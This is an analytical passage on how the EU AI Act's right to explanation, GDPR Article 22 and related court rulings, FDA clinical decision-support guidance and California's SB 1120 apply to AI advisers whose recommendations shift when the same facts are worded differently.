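Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it doesn't extend to a patient advised by a chatbot that is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device.

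The start date of Article 86 is also unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives August 2, 2026, and the amendment did not change that date. But it did postpone the rule that makes the listed uses high-risk, so a company could argue that Article 86 covers no system until December 2027.

Consumer groups want explanations that are good enough for people to challenge a decision (BEUC, *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). However, an explanation of one decision is unlikely to reveal a framing effect. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that its model recommended refusal because of late payments, without knowing that a differently worded letter would have led to approval. AlgoSoc also expects the article to have a limited effect because EU data protection law already contains a similar right.

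Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

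In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee sign off on each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application was then refused. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

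The same reasoning could extend to a hospital whose doctors approve nearly every recommendation within seconds, though this is less certain because the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies and a numerical score. Even if it does, the patient mainly gains a right to have a person review the case, and that review wouldn't expose a framing effect. Article 22 would therefore help a patient contest the advice but wouldn't require the hospital to find out why it was unreliable.

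A second ruling, from February 2025, may be more useful. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If the company wants to protect trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides what the customer may see.

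Explaining how different data would have changed a result is similar to testing for a framing effect. Suppose a loan applicant writes "I paid 10% of my bills late", and the bank's language model lowers her score. An explanation might say that she would have passed if only 5% had been late. To reveal a framing effect, the bank would have to reword her sentence as "I paid 90% of my bills on time", which states the same fact. The ruling probably doesn't require this, because the court referred to different data, not different descriptions of the same data. But an applicant who knows about framing effects could ask for it.

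The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment was part of a wider package that the Commission published in November 2025. Another proposal in the package would reword Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not affect how consistent they have to be.

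### American rules for doctors' software and insurers

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from that category. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must support or advise a health professional, use ordinary medical information instead of images or signals, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how it applies these conditions and recommends that developers describe the inputs, method, supporting evidence and known limitations in plain language.

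The condition that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation is a poor safeguard against framing effects, because the reasons given for a single recommendation can all be sound even if rewording the same case would have changed it. The FDA may therefore leave a framing-sensitive adviser unregulated because a doctor can check its reasons, even though that check can't reveal the sensitivity.

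The FDA has also warned about automation bias, especially when a clinician has to act too quickly to weigh other information. Software for urgent decisions is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption. The 2026 revision is more lenient than the 2022 version in another respect. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. That first condition should exclude many of the cases where framing matters most, since wording can influence advice most when several options are defensible.

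The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. If its intended use makes it a medical device, the FDA can ask for evidence that it is safe and effective. The agency could ask for tests with reworded questions as part of that evidence, though the decision-support guidance doesn't call for them.

Congress had not passed any of the main federal bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, so states do much of the work of regulating automated decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, a type of claims decision that the European Commission's examples leave off the high-risk list. Under the law, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The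 insurer's tool must take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and the insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and revise it to maximize accuracy and reliability.

The term "reliability" is broad enough to cover inconsistency in a tool that recommends approval when a doctor's letter mentions a 60% chance of success but refusal when it mentions a 40% chance of failure. State regulators can inspect the tool, so they could test it by submitting the same claim in both wordings. But the law doesn't require this test, and the physician who decides on a refusal reads the same letter, so its wording may sway the physician too.
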